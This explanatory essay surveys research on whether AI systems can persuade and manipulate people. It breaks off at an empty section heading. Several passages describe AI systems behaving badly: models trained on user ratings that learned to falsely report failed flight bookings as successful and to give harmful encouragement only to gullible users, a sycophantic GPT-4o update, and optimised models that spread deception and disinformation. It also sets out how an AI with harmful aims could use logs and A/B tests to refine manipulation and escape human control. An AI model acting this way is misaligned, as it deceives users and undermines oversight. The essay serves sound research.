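# Can a highly capable AI manipulate people, and how far could its skill exceed the human level?

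## What is manipulation, and why would an AI need it?

AI persuasion occurs when an AI system changes what people believe or do by communicating with them. AI manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or subverting a person's reasoning, for instance through deception or the exploitation of a weakness. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own, and many now handle images and speech as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that 700 million people use OpenAI's ChatGPT each week, up from 200 million a year earlier, and that tens of millions use AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner.

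Much of the interest in AI manipulation concerns elections, fraud and advertising. A smaller literature is about whether an AI with harmful aims could gain power over the physical world by getting people to act for it. Some writers think a sufficiently capable system could persuade almost anyone to do almost anything. Others think there are fairly narrow limits to what any speaker, however clever, can persuade people to do.

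### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses an example in which Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. Suppose he wants her to lend him her savings. He can show her the true accounts of his business and a plan for repaying her, and let her judge them, which is rational persuasion. He can forge the accounts to make her believe something false, which is deception. He can say nothing false but remind her every evening of what he did for her when she was ill, until refusing makes her feel like a bad friend, which is manipulation. Or he can threaten to send her private letters to her employer unless she lends him the money, which is coercion.

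*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, classifies these terms as most AI researchers now do. Persuasion covers any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour. Manipulation is a kind of persuasion, and deception is a kind of manipulation. Coercion is separate because it forcibly narrows the target's choices. The philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished coercion from manipulation in a similar way. For Raz, a threat interferes with a person's options, while manipulation leaves the options unchanged and corrupts how the person chooses among them.

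Philosophers have not agreed on what the forged accounts and the guilt trip have in common. If manipulation means bypassing reason altogether, only things like hypnosis and subliminal advertising (in their exaggerated popular versions) qualify, and nothing that Irving does to Tonya counts. If it means any non-rational influence, it includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which fits the forgery but not nagging or peer pressure, because the target can hardly fail to notice those. Definitions based on trickery also have trouble with nagging, while those based on pressure fit nagging well but forgery badly. In 1978 Joel Rudinow combined the two, defining manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. This covers the cases but doesn't explain why two such different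 things should share a name. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that the search for a definition is a mistake, because influences lie on a continuum from clear manipulation to clear non-manipulation, with no sharp boundary. There is no consensus about where on that continuum to place a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate, when "10% fatality rate" is equally true and would make consent less likely.

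Most of these accounts of manipulation refer to the manipulator's intent, but it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on AI-driven persuasion, therefore defines manipulation without reference to intent. Its example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, although Google did not want the chatbot to convince him of that.

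The dispute has practical effects on what evaluators measure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of current models, puts persuasion and manipulation under one heading and treats a significant shift of opinion as success at both. On that measure a model that changes a mind with accurate statistics scores the same as one that does it by lying. Akbulut and colleagues count two things separately: how often a model uses manipulative tactics, which they call propensity, and how far people's beliefs and behaviour change, which they call efficacy. Propensity stands in for the harm of the process, since a manipulation attempt disrespects its target even when it fails, and efficacy stands in for harmful outcomes. (The EU's AI Act looks mainly at outcomes, and bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause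 or are likely to cause significant harm.)

Across nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. If that result holds up, counting those tactics is a poor way to measure a model's influence. It also suggests that an AI with harmful aims might influence people effectively with carefully selected true statements. The fairness of an AI's methods is central to the ethics of influence, but it matters less than whether they work when the question is what an AI could get people to do.

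### Why software would need people

A model running in a data centre can send messages and, if its operators allow, use a computer. It cannot carry a vial across a laboratory or replace a failed power supply, and many organisations require a human signature before money moves or an order takes effect. Its operators can also switch it off. An AI whose aims people did not share would need some people to do things for it and others not to stop it.

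Estimates of how long this dependence will last vary widely. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports an interview in which Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the evaluation organisation METR, describes "self-sustaining AI", meaning AI systems so fully integrated with factories, mines and robots that they could keep growing in number without any human physical or mental labour. She thinks this could come within ten years. In the same interview, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years. Under either forecast, there is a period when AI systems are highly capable and people still run the machinery.

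Manipulation is only one way through that period. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where it is one of six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. According to an online reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 8*, the others are intelligence amplification (the AI improving itself), strategizing, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it prefers. An AI that could hack a bank or earn money openly would have less need to talk a clerk into a transfer. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater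 power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if the better comparison were an elephant and a mouse, since the elephant's far larger brain does not give it the dominance over mice that humans have.

Some arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe give manipulation a small role. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky defines "defeat" as people being killed, enslaved or forcibly contained, and explicitly excludes subtle manipulation. In scenarios like his, manipulation is at most a means to defeat.

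In *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes examined persuasion as a possible danger in its own right. She wrote mostly about the effects on society, where persuasive systems could help ideologies spread and keep their followers, and in the extreme case produce stable authoritarianism or closed communities that cannot cooperate. She also described three levels of persuasive ability concretely enough to test.

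- "Highly competent persuasion": a person knows that the AI may be lying and can fake videos, talks to it for as long as they like, and has about an even chance of coming away trusting it above other sources for the next few days.
- A companion bot: after some months of free use, about half of users have an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would.
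- An assistant bot: it proves so reliable on everyday matters that about half of users turn to it on questions they cannot check, and let it filter their news.

Barnes estimated a 15% chance that the first would be technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and a 30% chance for each of the others. She called these "very made-up numbers". She was doubtful because evolution should have made people hard for strangers to manipulate, the CIA's MKUltra mind-control research had little success, and political canvassing seems to have small effects. Overall, she judged the threat to be perhaps ten times smaller than that of an AI seeking power by any means. The user numbers show that one of her conditions, that people would spend a lot of time with AI companions and assistants, is now much closer to being met, but they don't show whether that time brings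 the influence she feared.

### The chain from words to power

To turn messages into lasting power, an AI has to reach people, influence them, get them to act, and keep the power it gains. Suppose its plan requires an accounts clerk to send company money to an outside account. A mail filter may stop the message, or the clerk may not believe it. A clerk who does believe it may put off the payment or find that the bank wants a second signature. If the money does go out, an auditor may notice, the bank may reverse the payment, and the company may shut the system down, leaving the AI worse off than before.

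Any link can fail on its own, and strength in one does not make up for the complete failure of another. *Levels of superpersuasion*, an essay that ranks possible degrees of the skill, gives the example of a chess program that is far better than any human but will lose to a mediocre player if it can use only half its pieces. Influence can also be large without having the intended effect. As *Artificial Influence* recounts, Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but his readers demanded food safety standards instead.

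An AI has some advantage over a human swindler because it can approach far more people. A swindler has time for a few dozen victims, while a system talking with millions can fail nearly every time and still find someone who does what it wants. But if a hundred thousand attempts fail, any one of those people could report it, so approaching many people may help the AI gain influence but make it harder to keep power.

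Most experiments test little besides the influence link. Researchers supply the access by paying people to take part, and when they measure action, the stakes are low. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison of AI with expert humans, measured real donations to charity, but Linch (2026) points out in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the sums were fractions of a pound.

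### Levels of skill

Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, proposes a rough scale with four levels. The lowest is the median person. The second is the median professional doing their own job, such as a salesperson selling or a diplomat negotiating. The third is the best humans at each kind of influence, and Linch's examples include Zhou Enlai in diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation. The top level, usually called "superpersuasion", is clearly superhuman, which means meaningfully better than even these people in several important respects. This is a much lower bar than Bostrom's, since a system could outdo Clinton in conversation without outweighing the rest of civilisation.

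A single position on this scale can mislead, because persuasion is, in Linch's phrase, "a loose family of abilities". Knowing many facts helps in arguing about policy, while selling depends on bringing someone to a decision. Building trust can take months and a good memory for what the other person said. Leading a movement means affecting what thousands of people believe about each other, most of whom the leader will never speak to. People can be good at one of these and bad at another (a champion debater may be a hopeless salesman), and there is no reason to expect AI systems to be equally good at all of them. Barnes's companion and assistant bots would influence people through trust, and might never win an argument.

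### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

In the usual experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, have a conversation, and rate the statement again. A control group does the same without any attempt at persuasion, because people's answers also change when they reconsider or guess what the researchers would like to hear. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups, in percentage points (pp).

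In a hypothetical experiment, 300 people rate the statement "The city should charge cars to enter the centre", and researchers randomly assign 100 of them to each of three conversations.

| Conversation | Mean before | Mean after | Shift | Effect against control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With an AI persuader | 45 | 58 | +13 | 11 pp |
| With a human persuader | 45 | 54 | +9 | 7 pp |
| Control: a chat about cooking | 45 | 47 | +2 | – |

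The AI's effect is 13 − 2 = 11 pp, and its lead over the human is 11 − 7 = 4 pp. The 11 pp is an average change in people's views, not the share of people who changed their minds. Everyone may have moved by 11 points, or 22 of every 100 people may have moved by 50 points and the other 78 not at all. The difference would matter a lot to anyone who needed only a few committed helpers.

Hackenburg and colleagues used this design with ten British policy questions, text conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. They compared ratings after the conversation and adjusted for each person's starting rating, which gives nearly the same result in a randomised experiment. Members of the public acting as persuaders had an effect of 4.7 pp, with a range of statistical uncertainty (the 95% confidence interval) from 3.3 to 6.1.

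Effects from different studies can be compared only if their control groups are similar. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, the control group read information cards that favoured one side, so the effects measure what a conversation with the model adds to one-sided reading. The same persuader would probably have a smaller measured effect in this design than in one where the control group chatted about nothing in particular.

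Ratings are also only self-reports, given minutes after the conversation. Barnes notes that some professed beliefs work more as signals of belonging to a group than as guides to action, and that these are probably easier to change. Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure something closer to action by asking participants to commit in principle to a course of action and then to put money on it. They used small losses as a stand-in for large ones because research ethics forbids inflicting real harm on participants.

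## How could an AI learn what moves people?

Human persuaders learn mostly by practice. A salesman talks to perhaps a few thousand customers a year, remembers some of them, and forms a rough idea of what works. According to the usual argument, an AI could become much better than the salesman in three steps. First, it reads what people have written about minds in general and about themselves. Then it uses this material to build a model that predicts how a person will respond to a message. Finally, it tries many strategies, on the model or on real people, and keeps the ones that work.

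A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay about AI and political power, argues that persuading someone mainly means working out what they want to get or avoid, then choosing arguments that connect your proposal to those wants. On this account, if you can simulate the person accurately, persuasion becomes an optimisation problem, because you can test many arguments on the simulation and see which work best. If you can't simulate individuals, you can sort people into groups and learn which arguments work on each group.

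Another commenter replied that this leaves out most of what famous manipulators did. Charles Manson held his followers with drugs and power games as well as words, and the same words have a different effect when they come from a large, frightening man, a small child or an AI. But the commenter had no real argument against simulating a person and repeating what succeeds, and wrote that it "feels like it should work". Whether it works depends on how accurately the AI models the person and whether it can tell which of its attempts succeeded.

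### What reading can teach

A language model's training begins with predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, including psychology textbooks, sales manuals, novels, and forum posts in which people explain why they left a marriage or joined a church. Having some picture of the two people in a quarrel helps a model predict the next line. A model can therefore learn a good deal about what people want and fear without anyone intending to teach it.

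Text records the reasons people give better than the reasons they act on. A man who bought a car because the salesman flattered him will probably write that he chose it for its good mileage. Written records also rarely show a message together with what its reader did afterwards, so a model needs data on behaviour to learn how messages affect what people do.

### How well models predict people

Binz, Akata and colleagues trained a model on such data in *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025). They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text. It covers more than 60,000 participants and 160 experiments. The model reads a description of the task and a participant's choices so far, and predicts the next choice. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026),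 this training improves prediction even for participants and experiments the model has not seen.

Binz and colleagues also proposed Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical objections to reading so much into its performance. These objections would matter little to a manipulator, because a forecast of someone's choice is useful whether or not the forecaster thinks like a human. A more serious limit here is that most of the experiments are simple laboratory tasks, such as choosing repeatedly between two gambles, and few involve anybody trying to change the participant's mind.

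Work from 2024 by Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues is closer to persuasion. They had GPT-4 forecast the results of 70 survey experiments with American participants, and its forecasts correlated with the measured effects at about 0.85, where 1 would mean they rise and fall exactly in step. That is impressive, but a persuader refining its technique mostly needs to predict which of two good arguments for the same policy will do better, which is harder than telling strong treatments from weak ones across 70 different experiments.

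Other researchers try to simulate particular people. A "digital twin" is a language model that is given a lot of information about one person and then answers new questions as that person would. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers asked participants the same questions again two weeks later and measured each twin's accuracy relative to the person's consistency. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the twin matches 68%, the twin's normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 0.85.

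*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports the twins' scores on this scale. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the twins scored 0.83 from interviews alone and 0.86 when they also had survey answers. They scored 0.80 on a personality test and 0.66 on economic games. Twins that had only demographic facts about a person scored 0.74 on the General Social Survey, 0.09 lower than twins that had only a two-hour interview.

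A later dataset, Twin-2K-500, has more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans, including personality tests, reasoning problems and choices about prices. Twins built from it match 71.7% of a person's answers, which is about 88% of the rate at which people repeat their own answers. But *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* notes that the twins reproduce only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers checked. These effects include changes in people's choices when the same options are worded differently, which a manipulator would want to predict.

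Even the 71.7% accuracy is less impressive than it seems. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a large set of tests of the method, reports that twins' answers correlate with those of their humans at only 0.20 on average, and that twins are only modestly more accurate than the same language model without the personal information. Accuracy can be high even when correlation is low. If 70% of people agree with a statement, a model that answers "agree" for everyone is right 70% of the time without using any information about individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this pattern in personality questionnaires, where many models had a low average error because their answers stayed close to the population average. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, and only for some traits.

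Current models predict fairly well how groups of people will respond, but they predict individual responses badly. An AI could use such a model to discard weak arguments before trying the rest on people, but it could not yet rely on one to find the sentence that would work on a particular person.

### Training a model to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) provides the best evidence on trying strategies and keeping what works. Its three studies tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The control group had no persuasive conversation, and everyone else talked with a model for up to ten turns. They could stop after two, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

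The researchers tried two kinds of post-training, which trains a finished model further towards a chosen behaviour. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, here about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first study. This added 0.26 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The other method used a reward model, a second model that scores replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how persuasive the outcome would be. At each turn of a live conversation, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This closely resembles the procedure in the three-step argument, because a model learns from real conversations how listeners respond, and the persuader tests its replies on that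 model before using one.

The reward model added 2.32 percentage points to the persuasive effect of openly available models. The effect of a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which is in line with the reported gain of up to 51% from post-training. This made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. The same method added only 0.63 points on average to commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts resemble each other more, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. They also think their method understates what is possible, because the reward model chose only among drafts written under the same instructions.

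| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
| --- | --- |
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025) in place of an older one (August 2024) | 3.50 pp |
| Reward model, openly available models | 2.32 pp |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, against "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 pp |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 pp |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 pp |
| Personalisation | 0.43 pp |
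| Imitating persuasive conversations | 0.26 pp (within chance) |

The largest gain in the table was between two versions of GPT-4o. They are thought to be of equal scale, so the gain presumably comes from how OpenAI post-trained them, which the researchers could not inspect. By comparison, the fitted trend for scale predicts a gain of 3.19 percentage points from a hundredfold increase in computing power. That trend is clear only among models that Hackenburg and colleagues had post-trained in the same way, and they found no reliable link between scale and persuasiveness among models that companies had post-trained.

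They also compared eight instructions, most of them drawn from research on political persuasion. Telling the model to present facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.60 pp, 27% larger than the 8.34 pp from the plain instruction to be persuasive. Some techniques that psychologists have recommended for human canvassers did worse than the plain instruction. These included moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views. Claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, best predicted success. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 pp more persuasion.

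Claims also became less accurate as their number rose. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings closely tracked those of professionals in a validation test, rated 81% of claims across all conversations as accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The reward model lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on the models where it helped persuasion most, while fine-tuning on examples raised accuracy by almost 5 points but did not increase persuasion.

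False claims do not appear to make an AI more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy is probably a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly. It would not much hinder an AI with harmful aims, though false claims would make the AI easier to catch.

To see how far all the methods together could go, Hackenburg and colleagues selected the 500 conversations whose combination of model, instruction, training and personalisation should have been most persuasive. These conversations had an effect of 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average condition, and almost 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the effect was 26.5 pp. Optimisation thus added six or seven points in this setting, though the newest models tested date from early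 2025 and the search was small by industrial standards. Hackenburg and colleagues later tested whether systems like these beat skilled people, in contests with champion debaters.

### How many strategies could an AI test?

Suppose an AI wants to know which of two ways of arguing for a charge on cars in the city centre works better. It uses each strategy in a number of conversations, chosen at random, and compares people's ratings afterwards. Companies call this an A/B test and run such tests all the time on web pages and advertisements. The number of conversations for each strategy is

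n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around the average. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the strategies are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a difference of 2 points, n = 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 4 = 2,450.

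One test therefore takes 4,900 conversations. A canvasser who talks to twenty people a day would need 245 working days to finish it. An AI that holds a million conversations a day, which is not many for a service as widely used as ChatGPT, could run about 200 such tests daily. The AI needs fewer conversations if it also has people's ratings from before the conversation. If those ratings correlate at 0.8 with the ratings afterward, about 880 conversations per strategy are enough.

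These numbers make learning look somewhat easier than it would be. If the AI tests 200 pairs of equally good strategies, about ten tests will still show a difference by chance, so it has to repeat the promising ones. Small improvements also take far more conversations to find than large ones, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed. To detect the 0.43 percentage points that personalisation added in the British experiments, an AI would need about 53,000 conversations for each strategy, so a million conversations a day would allow nine tests a day. As the AI uses up the large improvements, the remaining ones will take longer to find even at this rate. The calculation also doesn't show how many better strategies there are to find.

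It also assumes that people rate their agreement after every conversation. The British participants did so because researchers paid them, but ordinary chatbot users don't. If 1% of users answered a question about their opinions, a million conversations a day would provide enough answers for two tests a day, and the people who answered would not be representative of all users.

### What a deployed system can observe

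Companies observe a great deal about their users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each of 15 versions of the model, Meta's team sampled recent conversations, had paid annotators judge which replies were more engaging, trained a reward model on those judgements, and used it to train the chatbot. The team then compared new and old versions on random groups of users for seven days. Seven of the eight versions it released publicly increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one of two measures.

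This is the loop of trying things and keeping what works, run on real people at scale. It optimized for how much people used the product. The team also recorded whether a user replied within ten minutes, gave a thumbs up or sent a heart, but found these signals noisy and relied mainly on the annotators. None of the signals shows whether anyone changed their mind.

Engagement is a doubtful substitute for belief change. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers varied the emotional language and apparent personality of a chatbot asking for donations. The changes affected how much people trusted the chatbot and how empathetic they found it, but did not consistently affect how much they gave. In such a case, an AI that learned from trust ratings would get better at winning trust without raising more money.

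Training on the wrong signal can produce manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, without telling it to manipulate anyone. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings.

In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a flight and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In another, users talked about a temptation such as drug use and rewarded encouragement, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. In a third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went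 ahead. This third case is persuasion towards an action, but the researchers call its setup unrealistic because the simulated users always enjoyed the harmful choice and rated the chatbot well afterwards.

In the result that drew most attention, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users in the therapy setting liable to reward harmful encouragement. They hinted at this in those users' background descriptions, for instance by implying that a user was gullible or depended on the chatbot. The trained model gave those users harmful encouragement and the other 98% sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language detected no change. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely reporting successful bookings and instead steered people away from booking, which is harder to spot.

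Simulated users are weak evidence about real ones, since an 8-billion-parameter model playing a gullible person is easier to fool than most people. But a similar failure reached real users within months. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which probably weakened a signal that had kept flattery in check. Its A/B tests before release looked good because the people who tried the model liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

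*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a mechanism by which flaws in human ratings lead a model to favour agreement over accuracy. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examines three families of open models at successive stages of training and finds that sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, arises mainly before any training on preferences. If so, models learn part of this skill from earlier training text and examples, and feedback at most strengthens it.

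A model's ability to target susceptible people also depends on whether it can recognise them. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) points out that Williams and colleagues made susceptible users recognisable. If a model cannot tell gullible users from wary ones, it has to treat them alike, and training should in theory optimise for the average across all types of user.

The training signal could also come from people's actions, such as purchases and votes, instead of individual ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, while a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. Instructions to stay truthful did not prevent the increases in deception and disinformation. Sales and votes are also counted in the real world. An AI that sells things can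 see who buys, so the lack of a signal is a weaker objection for selling and fraud than for politics.

Lasting loyalty would be especially hard for an AI to learn to inspire, because the results take so long to appear. Suppose it wants to learn how to make people so attached to it that they would take a risk for it six months later. It can try a hundred approaches at once on different people, but it must wait half a year for the final results, so it can improve on them only twice a year. Each person provides only one data point, which friends, news and changes of mood will also have affected. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expects superhuman persuasion to arrive long after superhuman mathematics, partly for this reason, since a mathematical proof can be checked immediately. When Williams and colleagues tried to train models on conversations of up to ten turns, the training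 became unstable, and the models were no more harmful than those trained on one or two turns.

### Does it help to know the person?

The evidence so far suggests that personalisation makes an AI only slightly more persuasive, even though knowledge of the victim is often a human manipulator's main asset. Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation in three ways. They put a participant's opening opinion and reasons into the instructions, fine-tuned models on conversations that included facts such as age, education and party, and gave the same information to the reward model. None of these methods added more than 1 percentage point.

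Other researchers are more optimistic. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) presents a review by the psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, in which individualised messages generally do better than generic ones. The disagreement probably comes partly from what tailored messages are compared with. *Sensed but Not Told* notes that they can beat generic alternatives, while large studies find that tailoring adds little to strong generic instructions. It is easier to improve on a bland advertisement than on a model already arguing as well as it can. Some studies also measure how persuasive people find a message rather than whether it moves them.

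Personalisation can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals tailored to the recipient raised more than generic ones in one study but not in the other, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. This fits the results on digital twins. If a model's description of a person is only loosely accurate, some of its tailoring will be wrong for that person, which cancels part of the gain. That would explain why personalisation has added little, and better data could change it. But most people may respond to much the same arguments, in which case better data would help only a little.

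### What longer memory might change

The experiments gave models only a questionnaire or a few sentences about each person. A chatbot that someone has used for two years has thousands of their messages, written in many moods and for many purposes. Teeny tells Kellogg Insight that people often write to a chatbot as they would to a confidant. A chatbot could also prompt them to reveal information useful for targeting them.

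Long logs could also help supply the missing signal. Someone who argues with a chatbot about joining a union on Monday, and asks on Friday how to fill in the membership form, has revealed their decision without a survey. A chatbot that can also read their email or calendar would have more evidence. Logs from millions of people would contain many such delayed results, including some about loyalty and trust, and an AI could study years of past conversations without waiting for new ones. It would still have to work out whether the conversations caused the results, since the people who brought up joining may have been going to join anyway. Unlike randomised tests, old logs mostly don't avoid this problem.

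In the closest test of memory so far, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's had the results of a long questionnaire, and a third's had no information about them. People felt closer to the chatbot over time, equally in all three groups. Neither kind of personalisation made people accept more of the chatbot's bad suggestions in a final task.

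Two smaller results point the other way. People whose chatbot remembered them accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, and the amount they revealed about themselves rose faster from day to day. The researchers did not correct these exploratory analyses for the many comparisons they made, so either result could be due to chance. After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know you too early. But the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day, so the instructions to personalise may have caused the effect.

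Five days of relationship advice from a chatbot that wasn't trying to influence anyone towards a goal can't show what two years of shared history would do. The reply that long logs will make the difference therefore remains plausible but almost untested. A deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed while it talks to people, and the logs, A/B tests and training runs belong to the company. An AI working against its developer would need access to them, or would have to keep its own records of what worked. A developer may also unintentionally make its models skilled at influencing people by training them on sales, ratings or engagement, as happened in a small way with the model that lied about flight bookings.

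## Do AI systems already out-persuade skilled people?

In text conversations with strangers about politics, the best AI systems now change people's minds more than skilled humans do. The main evidence is *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a set of four experiments by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities. In most earlier comparisons, AI systems and humans were about equally persuasive.

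### Early comparisons

In 2019 IBM's Project Debater, a system built for competitive debating, argued before an audience that the state should subsidise preschool. It lost to Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion. The audience judged the system's content more enriching than his by 58% to 20%, but support for the subsidies fell from 79% to 62%.

A few years later, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* described experiments in which a single message from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 moved Americans' views on policies such as a public smoking ban about as far as one from a layperson did. The researchers warned that experts might write more persuasive messages. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), Hackenburg and Ibrahim tested this with 4,955 participants. GPT-4 was about as persuasive as the experts, and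 more persuasive on some issues.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate for ten minutes, either against each other or against GPT-4. Half of the opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and party. Without these facts, GPT-4 had no clear lead over human opponents. With them, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81% higher than against a human who lacked them. The paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that claim because of a calculation error, so the experiment no longer shows that personalisation made the difference.

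*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who were paid for persuading successfully. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, while a persuader argued in a text chat for an answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, and the answer a human argued for 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers, which people chose 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for them and 35.4% when a human did. Another model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead over the same humans.

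Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about a point with each question, mainly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. When people stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice less often afterwards, 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. This suggests that an AI would have trouble misleading the same person repeatedly, at least about things the person can judge.

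*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the GPT-4 debates and the quiz. On average, AI was more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations, a difference that is negligible in practice and well within chance. But the search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single message instead of a conversation. The results also varied between studies much more than chance would produce, so the average is a poor estimate of how persuasive any particular system is.

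In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from 2024, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five raters judged each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. It generally scored higher than the humans on clarity and confidence, and about the same on convincingness and evidence. This is an impressive performance, but the raters weren't taking part in the debates, and a persuader usually has to convince the person it is talking to.

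### Against champion debaters and canvassers

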